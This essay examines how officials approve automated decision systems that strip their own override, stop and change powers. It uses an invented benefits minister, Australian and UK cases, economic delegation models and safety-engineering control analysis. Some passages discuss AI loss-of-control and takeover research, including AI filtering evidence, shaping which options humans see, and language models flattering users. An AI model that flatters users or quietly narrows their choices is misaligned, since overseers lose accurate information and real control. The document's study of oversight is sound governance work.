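# Why officials approve technical systems that remove their own powers, and which safeguards address it

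## What it means to approve away a power

Unintended self-displacement happens when an official approves a technical system that removes one of the official's own powers, without meaning to give that power up. The official may be a minister, agency head or board member. The system is often used for automated decision-making, in which a computer makes or largely determines an official decision. Economists who study delegation and researchers who study human oversight of AI have described parts of this pattern under other names.

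In an invented example, the law says that a minister of social security "may" stop a claimant's payment after three missed appointments, so she has always been free to let a payment continue. Her department proposes a new system to replace the paperwork of its local offices. She asks about cost, accuracy and security, gets good answers and approves it. Eighteen months later a flood cuts off a valley town, and 312 claimants miss their appointments. She lawfully decides, in writing, that their payments should continue, but her officials have no way to carry out the decision, and the payments stop on Friday. The caseworkers' screen shows each cancellation but has no field for changing one. The supplier's contract covers two rule changes a year, the next in October, and doesn't oblige the supplier to act on instructions about particular people. The clerks who used to work out payments by hand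 left when the local offices closed.

In economics, the minister is a principal, someone who holds a power and assigns a task. An agent carries out the task and usually knows more about it than the principal does. The minister's caseworkers and her supplier are both agents. The software may count as one too. *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, by McCubbins, a privacy engineer at Google, allows for treating algorithms either as extensions of existing agents or as agents themselves. McCubbins describes representative government as a chain of delegations in which everyone who delegates is short of information and time. Unlike a civil servant, software at the end of that chain is unaffected by rewards and sanctions. The minister can threaten a stubborn official with dismissal, but she needs a working control over a payment module.

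Delegation means giving another party the right to decide, whether by law, by contract or by the way a system is built. The minister delegated through the system's design, and none of her papers described it as delegation. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that public procurement now amounts to this kind of delegation, because a government formally hands public authority to a system's design when it buys the system.

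The minister still has formal authority but lacks real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. People often have the first without the second. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

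The term "wiring diagram" can mean a drawing of either kind of authority. For an engineer, it is a picture of the physical connections and layout of an electrical system, as defined in *Wiring Diagram*, an entry in POSC Caesar's technical reference library. By extension, it can show which parts of any system can inform, command or stop which others. In government offices, the phrase is slang for a chart of who reports to whom. The 9/11 Commission uses it in that sense in *How to Do It?*, its report's chapter on reorganising the US government, where it ranks the quality of people above the quality of "the wiring diagrams". It also warns there of bodies with "great nominal authority and little real power". In the invented department, every line on the reporting chart leads up to the minister, but the engineers' drawing has no line from her office, or from anyone who answers to her, to the part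 of the system that releases payments.

### Three kinds of loss

An official can lose the legal right to decide, the information needed to decide well, or the practical means to carry out a decision.

The loss of a legal right can be found in the text of a statute or signed instrument. But statutes that permit automated decisions can leave the right intact. Under the UK's *Social Security Act 1998*, a computer may make the Secretary of State's benefit decisions if an officer acting under the Secretary of State's authority is responsible for its operation. Australia's *National Health Act 1953* treats administrative action by a computer program as the action of the person responsible for the arrangement. A lawyer reading provisions like these would correctly conclude that the invented minister still has all her legal powers. The lawyer might add that her department has acted unlawfully. A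 commentary in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, points out that automated benefit decisions without human oversight may be an unlawful delegation or an unlawful "fettering" of discretion, which means restricting in advance how one will use it. A court that agreed could quash the cancellations afterwards, but it could not add a field to the screen by Friday.

The loss of information is the kind that Aghion and Tirole analysed. In their model, a principal who keeps formal authority can always reverse the agent. But a principal who knows little about the options does better to accept the agent's proposal than to risk picking something worse, so the agent ends up in control. Too much work has the same effect, because a principal with too many decisions to study endorses many poor ones without wanting to. The minister would have been in this position if the flood had never appeared in her briefings,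 and one telephone call from the valley could have given her the missing information.

She knows about the flood, who the 312 people are and what she wants done, but she lacks the power to make it happen. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat knowledge and power as separate conditions for overseeing an AI system effectively. "Epistemic access" is sufficient knowledge of the situation, and "causal power" is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Their other two conditions are self-control and fitting intentions. Someone without causal power may still have what they call pseudo-options, which only seem to influence the system. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a setting in which the person's actions count for nothing by default.

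*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly separates whether the people in charge are able to act from whether a workable intervention is available. The first depends on their permissions, skills, willingness and grasp of the situation, and the second on the effort, time and cost involved. The minister largely meets the first condition but not the second. This matters for the choice of remedy, because a briefing, a training course or a clearer explanation of the system's output can restore information but cannot help someone who has no way to get instructions carried out. It also limits how far the economic model applies, since Aghion and Tirole's principal who keeps formal authority can always reverse the agent, whereas the invented minister cannot.

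A design can remove some practical means and leave others. Override is the ability to replace a system's output in a single case, stop authority is the ability to suspend the whole system, and change authority is the ability to alter its rules, code or model after approval. The minister has no override, and her change authority is slow and expensive to use. She may still have stop authority, but using it would stop everyone's payments.

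A loss of means is often partial, and an official may exaggerate it. In spring 2022 most UK benefits were due to rise by 3.1 per cent, while forecasters expected prices to be roughly 8 per cent higher than the year before. Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, partly blamed old computer systems for his decision not to raise benefits further. *'Computer says no'* (Soteriou, 2022) reported that he said many of the systems allowed only one increase a year, and that he admitted this "sounds like an excuse". *IT constraints can shape policy design*, Tetlow's analysis for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, found that the constraint was real but much smaller than Sunak had described. Universal Credit, the newest benefit, ran on a modern system that could take new rates very quickly. Older benefits such as Jobseeker's Allowance ran on decades-old systems that needed a few months' notice.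 This difference helps to explain why the government raised Universal Credit by £20 a week when the pandemic arrived but gave nothing similar to people on the older benefits. Sunak could still have ordered an increase that reached people later in 2022. He went ahead with a change to National Insurance, a payroll tax, even though it also had to wait for software updates. Tetlow concluded that he did not raise benefits further because he preferred not to. When an official says that a computer system made a decision impossible, someone should check whether the system would only have delayed it.

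### Three questions for every case

Stories about officials and computers tend to run together, and three questions help to keep them apart:

1. Could the approvers evaluate the design?
2. Did they lose a power they themselves held?
3. Was the loss unintended?

The question about evaluation concerns the verification gap, the difference between what an approver must know to judge a proposal and what the approver can check. The gap may be wide because the system is hard to understand, or because the approver wasn't given the relevant page. The invented minister could not have read the specification herself, but an engineer who had it could have told her within an afternoon whether a caseworker could change a result. An official who unknowingly signs away her own power displaces herself whether or not she could have evaluated the design, but the safeguard she needs depends on whether she could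 have. An approver who could have checked needs a prompt to look, while one who could not needs an independent expert or a simpler system.

Asking whose power was lost excludes many cases that look similar at first. Sunak, for example, was constrained by decades-old benefit systems that he had not approved. Officials often inherit constraints that other people built, which is different from approving the loss of their own powers.

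Intention is the hardest of the three to establish. An official whose system has caused harm has a motive to plead ignorance, and one who wanted to shed an awkward responsibility may find it convenient that it has passed to a machine. Later statements are weak evidence either way. Documents from the time of approval are better evidence, particularly if they show whether anyone asked who could overrule the system.

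### Delegation on purpose

Most delegation is deliberate, and modern government could not do without it. In English law, the Carltona principle, named after a wartime dispute over the requisition of a factory, routinely allows officials to decide in a minister's name. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) quotes the judges' reasoning from 1943 that ministers have so many functions that "no minister could ever personally attend to them". The minister loses no power, since she can still ask for any file and decide it herself. The principle has exceptions. In *Adams*, the court found that the rules on detention without trial in Northern Ireland required the Secretary of State to consider each case personally. Aghion and Tirole give another reason to delegate besides saving time, which is that agents take more trouble to inform themselves when nobody can overrule them.

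Sometimes a government goes further and gives up the right itself. Before 1998 the UK Treasury could give the Bank of England directions on monetary policy. Section 10 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* ended that by adding six words to an older statute: "except in relation to monetary policy". Anyone voting on the clause could see which power was being removed and from whom. Under section 19, the Treasury may still give such directions by order, after consulting the Governor, if it is satisfied that the public interest and extreme economic circumstances require them. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any event. The Treasury also kept access to information. According to the Bank of England's account of the Act, a Treasury observer may attend and speak at meetings of the committee that sets monetary policy, but not vote, and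 the Chancellor appoints four of the committee's nine members.

The Treasury understood the design and deliberately gave up one of its own powers. It lost the everyday legal right but kept the information and a way to take the power back in an emergency. The invented minister is in nearly the opposite position, because she still has the legal right but no way to use it.

### When the loss falls on someone else

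A real benefits system in Australia resembles the invented one and shows why it matters who has lost the power. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Until April 2022, the law required the decision-maker to reduce or cancel payments after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so staff had to consider whether a penalty was the right response, but the computer system did not change. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a member of staff at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, would decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, record the failure. The system then cancelled the payment immediately. It had no step for using the new discretion, and staff did not try to use it.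 The department unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people in this way before it paused such decisions in July 2024. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, put the total at 1,009, which includes 45 later cancellations.

The department had the knowledge to spot the problem, but it was split between two teams. The policy team knew that cancellation was automatic and assumed that the lawyers knew it too. The lawyers thought that the policy team understood what the amendment would do. Nobody seems to have intended the result. The system dated from 2018 and the discretion from 2022, so no official had signed the discretion away, and this was not a case of self-displacement. The software constrained the staff who handled the cases. Parliament also lost influence, because for more than two years its amendment made no difference to who kept their payments.

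These losses have different causes from self-displacement and call for different remedies. A senior official who narrows the discretion of junior staff often does so deliberately, perhaps so that similar cases are treated alike, and usually gains control. A department that runs a system contrary to statute gains power at the legislature's expense, and courts, ombudsmen and parliamentary committees exist partly to resist that. In self-displacement, the official with the most reason to protect a power approves its removal, so an explanation has to show why self-interest did not prevent it.

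Ministers act through their staff, so a design that takes discretion away from every caseworker may take it from the minister too. The practical test is whether an instruction from the top would still have an effect. In Australia it did, though imperfectly. The law gives the power to cancel payments to the department's Secretary, its most senior official, and on 4 July 2024 the Secretary ordered the pause. The 45 later cancellations came under a neighbouring provision, which the Secretary did not pause until 24 September. Returning the framework to lawful administration has taken far longer than stopping the unlawful decisions, and in August 2026 the department, DEWR, was still publishing updates on that work.

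## How a system's design moves power

An engineer reads a wiring diagram to check that a system will work. The same drawing can show who will hold which powers once the system is running, if the reader traces its lines with six questions in mind:

1. Who selects the record on which a decision rests?
2. Who sets the options?
3. What happens if nobody acts?
4. Who can override a single case?
5. Who can stop the system?
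6. Who can change it after approval?

Whoever chooses the data a system reads decides which facts can affect its decisions. In a paper office, a caseworker can add a note to a claimant's file explaining that a flooded road kept the claimant from an appointment. A program that reads only a table of kept and missed appointments cannot use that note. The person who specified the table has therefore ruled out floods as a reason for missing an appointment, probably without considering them.

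A form, a line of code or an AI model can fix the options open to an official. The supplier of a commercial model sets part of that range. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes three levels of control over such models. The supplier trains the model towards certain values, the buyer writes standing instructions, and the user asks the questions. Buyers and users can shift the advice only within the limits left by training. Park compared a Meta model before and after this kind of training, on 20 decisions with two options each. After training, it was much harder to reverse the model's recommendation by describing circumstances that would justify the other option. The more strongly a model favours one option, the larger the shift needed to reverse its recommendation. Park measures this shift as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities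 differ. It is at least 0.51 if the model favours one option 90 per cent of the time, and 1.61 if it does so 99 per cent of the time. An official who gets the same advice in every situation may mistake the supplier's setting for a considered professional view.

What a system does when nobody acts matters most when staff are busy. One system might cancel a payment unless a caseworker blocks it, while another prepares the cancellation and waits for a signature. A vendor could truthfully say that both keep a human in the loop, but on a day when nobody opens the queue, the first system cancels every listed payment and the second cancels none. Waiting is not always the kinder default, because in a system for new claims it leaves eligible people without payments.

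An override works only if someone has permission to use it, the software has a control for it, and the part of the system that sends the money follows the corrected result. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which acts before or while a system runs, from oversight, which includes later review and governance. They argue that oversight can prevent harm only if some form of control is available. They also warn that a person who is there to approve a predetermined result provides only the appearance of oversight. A redesign can remove an override, as happened with an Australian tool for assessing older people's care needs.

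To assess stop authority, the reader has to find out what else stops when someone uses it. The Secretary of the Australian department that unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments could pause the cancellations while other payments continued. The invented minister could not pause cancellations without stopping other payments, so she would hesitate to use the power. Change authority depends on who can edit the code and how quickly. If a supplier edits it, the contract may limit a minister more than any statute does.

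### The minister's system before and after

In the invented department, caseworkers in the old local offices kept the appointment records and could write down why someone had missed an appointment. After a third missed appointment, a caseworker who thought the payment should stop sent a form to a payments clerk. If no form came, the clerk kept paying. The minister could phone the head of a local office about a named person. The head would then tell the clerk to keep paying, and the clerk would report back. A diagram of this arrangement would show instructions running down from the minister to the payment and reports running back up.

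The new system has an appointments database, a rules module and a payment module, all run by the supplier. The database counts missed appointments. When the count reaches three, the rules module sends a cancellation, and the payment module stops the money on the next payment day. The caseworker gets a notice, and the minister receives monthly totals.

| Question | Local offices | New system |
|---|---|---|
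| Who selects the record? | The caseworker, who can add a note | Whoever specified the database |
| Who sets the options? | The statute: stop or continue | The rules module: stop at three |
| What if nobody acts? | The payment continues | The payment stops |
| Who can override a case? | The caseworker, the head of the office or the minister | Nobody in the department |
| Who can stop the system? | The minister, office by office | Perhaps the minister, but everyone's payments would stop |
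| Who can change the rules? | The minister, by instruction to staff | The supplier, twice a year, at the department's request |

The new drawing lacks several links that the old one had, and adding them back one at a time shows which the minister needed. With a live map of missed appointments, she would hear about the flood sooner, but the payments would still stop on Friday. If the contract allowed monthly rule changes, claimants in the next flood might do better, but the 312 people in the valley would probably still lose this week's money. If the caseworker's screen had a "continue payment" field that the payment module followed, the minister could keep the payments going by telephoning her staff, as she used to. She therefore needed the link from the caseworker to the payment module, which is well below her in the drawing and which few people would think of as hers.

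The supplier has not exactly gained the power the minister lost. It has no authority to choose who gets paid, and may not want any. Whoever wrote the rule made that choice once, for every claimant who would ever miss three appointments. Because the minister approved the system, she could even say she made the choice herself, eighteen months before she knew the facts.

### Control diagrams from safety engineering

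Engineers already have a method for drawing and testing such lines, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it to find hazards in aircraft, power stations and other complex systems. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, draws who controls what, looks for commands that could lead to those losses, and works out how each command might come about.

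The drawing places controllers with more authority higher up. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. Each controller, whether a person or a machine, has a way of choosing commands and a model of what is happening below, which the feedback updates. In the handbook's main example, an automatic unit applies an aircraft's brakes on landing, and the pilots can switch it off and brake by hand. The invented minister's clerks gave her a similar manual alternative, which she lost when the local offices closed.

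Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can make some flaws obvious. A controller may lack the feedback needed to choose a safe command, or two controllers may be able to send conflicting commands to the same component. Feedback may also go to someone who can't act on it, such as the minister's caseworker. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds that a human can appear in any part of the loop: the controller, the process under control, the sensing, or the actuation (the machinery that carries out a command). A caseworker who only keys in the computer's result is part of the actuation, whatever their job title.

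STPA goes furthest beyond an ordinary chart in its search for harmful commands. A command can do harm if it isn't given, is given in the wrong circumstances, is given at the wrong time, or lasts too long or ends too soon. The instruction "continue this payment" can go wrong in all four ways. On Friday nobody can give it. A minister who can keep any payment going could use the power to favour voters in a marginal seat. A rule change with the same effect would arrive in October, which is too late. An exception for the flood might still be running two years later, long after the road reopened. So an analyst using STPA would ask for both the override and limits and records on its use.

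An arrow in a control structure means only that the design includes some way to send a command. The *STPA Handbook* states that a control structure "does not assume obedience", so the recipient may not carry the command out. A drawing of the minister's system could include a reassuring arrow from her department to the supplier, labelled "change rules", but the analyst would find the delay only by asking about timing.

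The findings also depend on how the analyst sets up the analysis. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around the parts that its designers can control, which don't usually include ministers. Leaving ministers out is a real risk in work on AI. Researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to frontier AI, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). When *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted the method to AI systems, its boundaries did not explicitly cover governance mechanisms. The list of losses matters just as much. If it contains only wrong payments and leaked data, the minister's system could pass. The handbook allows any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, so an analyst could add "the minister cannot carry out a lawful decision about a claimant", but only if somebody thinks of it, and the minister in the example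 did not.

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, used STPA on Avola, a tool that applies welfare law as a set of coded rules in an unnamed Dutch city. Caseworkers use its advice when they decide who is eligible. The researchers drafted such a map, mainly from the city's public register of algorithms, and asked two city employees, two people from the municipal ombudsman's staff and two from civil society organisations to correct it. The city employees added the aldermen, local politicians who commission the system and rely on risk assessments to decide whether to approve it. The assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights gave no error rate and described errors as too marginal to quantify. In STPA's terms, approval is a command, and the aldermen had poor feedback on which to base it. This is a verification gap but not self-displacement,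 because de Troya and colleagues report no power that the aldermen lost by approving the tool.

The participants also pointed to things the map could not show. A civil society staff member observed that the register stressed the caseworker's final say but could not show the conditions in which caseworkers used it. Caseworkers might be short of time, and those who departed from Avola's advice might have to justify themselves to quality assurance staff. An ombudsman researcher said that the link between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the page. De Troya and colleagues add that politics affects what a map includes, because the people with a say in the documentation decide what to record. An official who wants to know whether an override works should therefore ask how many people used it last month and what happened to them afterwards.

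### The Chancellor Trap

Officials can keep their formal chain of command and still lose control if others decide what information reaches them. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that AI is likely to displace officials this way, more quietly than in scenarios of a sudden takeover. Real authority passes to whoever filters the evidence and drafts the decision. Niu draws this pattern from three episodes in Chinese imperial history.

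At the Qin court in the third century BC, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials. Some kept silent, some agreed with Zhao Gao, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. After that, the emperor could not check a report by asking other officials, because honest answers had become dangerous. Niu calls this a verification gap and compares it with the tendency of language models to agree with their users. The causes differ, since the officials were afraid, while training on human approval can encourage models to agree. But anyone who relies on the answers has a similar difficulty telling whether they are true.

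The Tang emperors lost control over which reports reached them and when. After the An Lushan Rebellion of the eighth century, they needed military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The messengers gradually gained the authority to put some reports first and hold others back. They had little need to forge anything, since news of a famine that arrived after the emperor had approved a campaign played no part in his decision. Niu finds a modern counterpart in AI systems that search an archive, rank what they find and pass only the top few documents to a language model. The user sees an answer with sources but doesn't know what the ranking left out. To make such omissions visible, Niu proposes that these systems log the documents they retrieved and then excluded, with a reason for each. An official asking who selects the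 record could request the same kind of log.

Under the Ming, power shifted to the officials who drafted the emperor's replies. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. The paperwork was too much for one person, so a Grand Secretariat developed to help. Its secretaries attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the slip in vermilion ink or write his own reply. Because approving took one brushstroke and rejecting meant redoing the work, he usually approved the draft. Niu expects fluent drafts from language models to have the same effect on busy officials.

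The Ming case comes closest to a ruler unintentionally displacing himself, because an emperor redesigned the government to gain power and left the throne dependent on its drafters. The Tang emperors also chose their arrangement, for its speed, and did not foresee where it would lead. Zhao Gao's test was a courtier's grab for power and involved no design for anyone to approve. A Ming emperor who cared about a case could still write a different reply and expect officials to act on it, but he had lost the time and information to use this override well, which is the loss that Aghion and Tirole analysed. The invented minister, by contrast, has the information but no override. Niu's history is therefore a good guide to the record, the options and the default, but a poor guide to the authority to override, stop or change a system.

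Niu also looked for statistical signs of the trap, reasoning that if highly digital administrations absorb their failures internally, fewer AI failures should become public. The data cover ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu took public failures from the AI Incident Database, which is compiled from press reports and other public sources, and measured digital administration with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates online government services. Niu compared each country with itself over time, allowed for a steady trend shared by all ten, and related each year's incidents to the previous year's index, which gave 80 observations.

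When a country's index rose by 0.1 on its scale of 0 to 1, the chance that the database recorded any incident there the following year tended to fall by about ten percentage points. The estimate is imprecise (a coefficient of −1.004 with a standard error of 0.498) and is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. A second method gave a result in the same direction, significant at the 5 per cent level, but could use only six of the countries. Among places with recorded incidents, the index did not predict the number per head.

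Even a precise version of this result would be weak evidence of lost control. A year without recorded incidents may have been a safe year, and Niu accepts that the data can't show whether an administration prevents failures or hides them. The measures also don't closely match the theory. The index covers online services in general, with or without AI, and the incident count includes any AI failure in the country, whether or not a government was involved. A country could improve its tax website and record few chatbot errors that year without any minister losing power. Niu points to the Robodebt scheme in Australia and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which harm built up for a long time in highly digital states before the public took much notice. These cases show that harm can exist when few incidents are reported, but we know about them because the harm eventually became public, so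 they can't show how often it stays hidden.

### Counting who can settle a decision

Decisions themselves would provide more direct evidence. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. But a low override rate might just mean that the advice was good.

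In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, the mathematician Alvin Moon and Boudreaux (2026) have also modeled how such power shifts, starting from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member to settle the decision. The metrics they propose are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways people lose influence: humans can lose their places in a decision, AI systems can gain places, or AI systems can shape which alternatives reach the humans.

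An invented example shows how the metrics work. A panel of five officials decides hard benefit cases by majority vote. Any three members can settle a case, so the panel has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three people from five. The department then automates some of the work and abolishes two seats. Any two of the remaining three officials can now decide a case, which makes three minimal coalitions. Later the department fills the two seats with AI systems, each with a vote.

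| Panel | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Made up only of officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five officials | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Three officials | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Three officials and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 |

The last panel's minimal winning coalitions match the original's in number and size but differ in membership. One consists of the three officials, six combine two officials with one AI system, and three combine one official with both AI systems. If the two systems run on the same model and always vote alike, any official who agrees with them wins, and the officials can outvote them only if all three agree.

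A system can shape the alternatives without having a vote. Suppose that the panel goes back to three officials, and that software prepares the list of options for a claimant who has missed three appointments. The panel could warn the claimant, suspend the payment or cancel it. Official A prefers warning, then suspension, then cancellation. Official B prefers suspension, then cancellation, then warning. Official C prefers cancellation, then warning, then suspension. Warning beats suspension, suspension beats cancellation, and cancellation beats warning, each by two votes to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes this pattern, known as a cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet studied in the eighteenth century.

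If the software lists only two of the three options, the one it omits determines the result. The panel votes to warn if cancellation is missing, to suspend if warning is missing, and to cancel if suspension is missing. Humans still cast every vote, and any two of them still make a majority. Boudreaux considers this the most subtle of the three routes, because people don't know about options they never see. However, if two of the officials had put warning first, the software could have defeated it only by leaving it off the list, and an official who knew the law might have noticed.

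Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. They treat it as the point of irreversibility and advise organisations to check well before then whether they could restore human decision-making. The definition needs to be read together with the membership metric, because a panel of five officials that acts only by unanimous vote also has just one minimal coalition, made up of all five, and each of them has a veto.

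The model measures what humans lose as a group, so it can miss what happens to a particular official. The hypothetical minister once needed a local office to keep a claimant's payment going, and now needs the supplier. People run both, so a count of humans and AI systems might show little change. An approver could adapt the metric by listing everyone whose cooperation she would need to change one result by Friday, and marking those who have to follow her instructions.

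## Why officials sign what they cannot check

An official may have good reason to approve a design she cannot evaluate. In the invented example, the minister's department knew far more about payment systems than she did and mostly shared her goals, so it was reasonable for her to trust its proposal. Aghion and Tirole's model, which distinguishes formal from real authority, shows when such trust benefits an official and what she loses by trusting too much.

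### The Aghion–Tirole model

A principal and an agent must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical until someone investigates, and some are bad enough that neither party would pick one blindly. The principal has a probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has a probability e. Each otherwise learns nothing. The principal's best project would give her a gain of B. If the agent gets its own favourite instead, her expected gain is only a share of that, a × B. The closer their interests, the closer a is to 1. An agent might prefer a different project because it is less work or better for its career.

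A principal who keeps authority picks her best project whenever she knows which it is. When she doesn't know, she accepts the agent's proposal, provided the agent has one. Leaving out the cost of investigating, her expected gain is:

EB + (1 − E)e·aB

A principal who delegates cannot overrule the agent. An agent that knows the projects picks its favourite, so her own knowledge helps only when the agent has none:

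e·aB + (1 − e)EB

In return she gets a better-informed agent, because an agent has more reason to investigate when nobody can overrule it.

Suppose that B is 100, E is 0.1 and a is 0.8. If the principal keeps authority, e is 0.9, and she can expect 10 from her own knowledge and 64.8 from the agent's proposals, a total of 74.8. If delegating raises e to 0.95, she can expect 76.5, so she should delegate. But she may have misjudged the agent, and a may really be 0.3.

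| | If a is 0.8 | If a is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep authority (e = 0.9) | 74.8 | 34.3 |
| Delegate (e = 0.95) | 76.5 | 29.0 |
| Effect of delegating | +1.7 | −5.3 |

The principal gains 1.7 if she is right about the agent and loses 5.3 if she is wrong. Delegating therefore benefits her on average only if she is at least 76 per cent sure that a is 0.8 rather than 0.3.

The gain comes entirely from the agent's extra effort. If e had stayed at 0.9, delegating would have given her 73, 1.8 less than keeping authority. That 1.8 is the value of being able to overrule the agent. It equals the chance that both of them know the projects (0.1 × 0.9) multiplied by what she gains from switching to her own favourite (20). For an official who seldom knows better than her advisers, the power to overrule them is worth very little on average, which helps to explain why she might not ask what has happened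 to it. The average is low because it includes every ordinary week, but in the week of the flood the minister knew exactly which payments should continue.

The bargain also changes when officials delegate to software. Making a payment module impossible to overrule does not make it investigate a claimant's circumstances more carefully. Its supplier might take more care if given more freedom, but a contract for two rule changes a year gives it little reason to. The minister would then give up control without getting the benefit that justifies delegation in the model, though she might still get others, such as cheaper administration.

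The principal in the model knows whether she is delegating, but the invented minister did not. She thought that the new system would be more accurate and that she would keep her power to intervene. Putting e = 0.95 into the formula for keeping authority gives 78.4, which is higher than every figure in the table. In fact she had delegated, which is worth 76.5. In an ordinary year nobody would notice a shortfall of 1.9. If a is really 0.3, the shortfall is 6.7. The model can therefore explain why a sensible official accepts proposals she hasn't checked, and why she sometimes gives up authority on purpose. To explain unintended self-displacement, we also need to explain why she misunderstood what her signature would do.

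An official's agent may have little reason to correct her. Aghion and Tirole show that the agent gains from helping her become better informed only if her favourite project would give it a larger share of its own best outcome than e, the probability that the agent will itself be informed. If e is 0.9, that share must exceed 90 per cent, so an expert agent whose interests differ even modestly from hers does better if she stays ignorant. Once the agent has the authority to decide, in the basic model it always gains if she is better informed, because she can no longer overrule it and may have an answer when it has none. By then the information comes too late to protect her authority, and Aghion and Tirole doubt that the agent would still always gain in a richer model.

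They also describe an exception to rubber-stamping that an official could use. If one of the plausible projects would actively harm the principal, and the agent can prove what each project does, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that its proposal is not the harmful one. She doesn't need to understand the rest of the proposal. The minister could have refused to sign until an engineer showed her a caseworker stopping a cancellation.

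### What an irrevocable approval adds

Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", a middle course between keeping authority and giving it up for good. The agent can act without asking first, and the principal can step in later, but only at a cost. In their example, the best project is sometimes worth less than the cost of reversing the agent's choice and sometimes more, and the principal overrules the agent only when it is worth more. They compare this to impeachment, by which a legislature can take back a president's authority if the matter is serious enough to justify the trouble.

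Extending the worked example over several years shows what reversibility is worth. Suppose the figures are annual, the system will run for ten years, and the principal finds out after one year whether a is 0.8 or 0.3. If it is 0.3 and she can't reverse the approval, she loses 5.3 a year, or 53 in all. If she can take her authority back for a one-off cost of 10, she loses 15.3. If reversal costs more than 47.7, she loses less by keeping the system for the remaining nine years, so the approval is irrevocable in practice even if her contract contains a termination clause.

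Reversibility also changes how sure an official needs to be before she signs. If she can't reverse the decision, she needs to be about 76 per cent sure that a is 0.8, but if reversing it loses her 10, she needs to be only about 47 per cent sure. So an official who can't evaluate a system may still be right to approve it, as long as she can find out soon enough if it was a mistake and can undo it without losing too much. If she wrongly believes that she can undo it, she will set too low a standard for approving it.

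When the buyer relies on a commercial AI model, the agent's interests may also shift after approval. Park calls this "stacked delegation", in which an organisation hands judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor sets. An ordinary principal can respond to a disappointing agent by changing its incentives or watching it more closely, but the buyer cannot change the vendor's training. The buyer's managers are still responsible for the decisions. In the example, a could fall from 0.8 to 0.3 in a later version of the model, and the buyer would have no setting to raise it again.

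### Legislatures that know too little

Legislatures often delegate to expert agencies, but their laws differ in how much they leave open. *Deliberate Discretion?* (Huber and Shipan, 2002) compares laws on the same subject in different places and argues that such differences are predictable. Texas, for example, wrote a comparatively long and specific law on managed care, a way of organising health services. Ireland passed a precise law on sexual harassment, while Germany's was much more open to interpretation.

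Huber and Shipan's theory of how legislative majorities write statutes has four factors: conflict between the legislature and the agency, conflict between the chambers of the legislature, legislative capacity, and the other means of control that a legislature can use. They tested it on changes to Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, because many states were legislating on the same issues in the mid-1990s. They found that political and institutional conditions significantly affected how majorities wrote statutes.

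Boushey and McGrath (2016) apply this reasoning to "citizen legislatures", the less professional assemblies of some US states. They expect these legislatures to pass vague laws that set general goals and leave the details to expert agencies. In a related study of state rulemaking, they found that agencies had the most influence in states with citizen legislatures, and that rulemaking increased most sharply where the legislature could not veto regulations. A legislature that can't write the details itself can therefore still limit how much power it gives away if it keeps a usable veto.

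This research supports part of the explanation of self-displacement, since it suggests that people who lack the capacity to settle the details leave more of them to experts. But the vagueness of a statute is visible to everyone. Legislators can read that "the agency shall make rules" and know roughly what power they have handed over, and they can pass another statute later. In most of these cases, then, the loss of power would not count as unintended.

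Legislators who delegate to an agency also get procedures in return that make up for their missing knowledge. According to Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Congress often creates an agency precisely because it cannot understand a field itself. Administrative law then requires the agency to give its true reasons for a decision, not just plausible ones it thought of afterwards, and to consider the whole record of evidence. A court can check both without knowing whether the decision was correct. The minister's payment module gives only the count of missed appointments as its reason for each cancellation, so she has much less to check.

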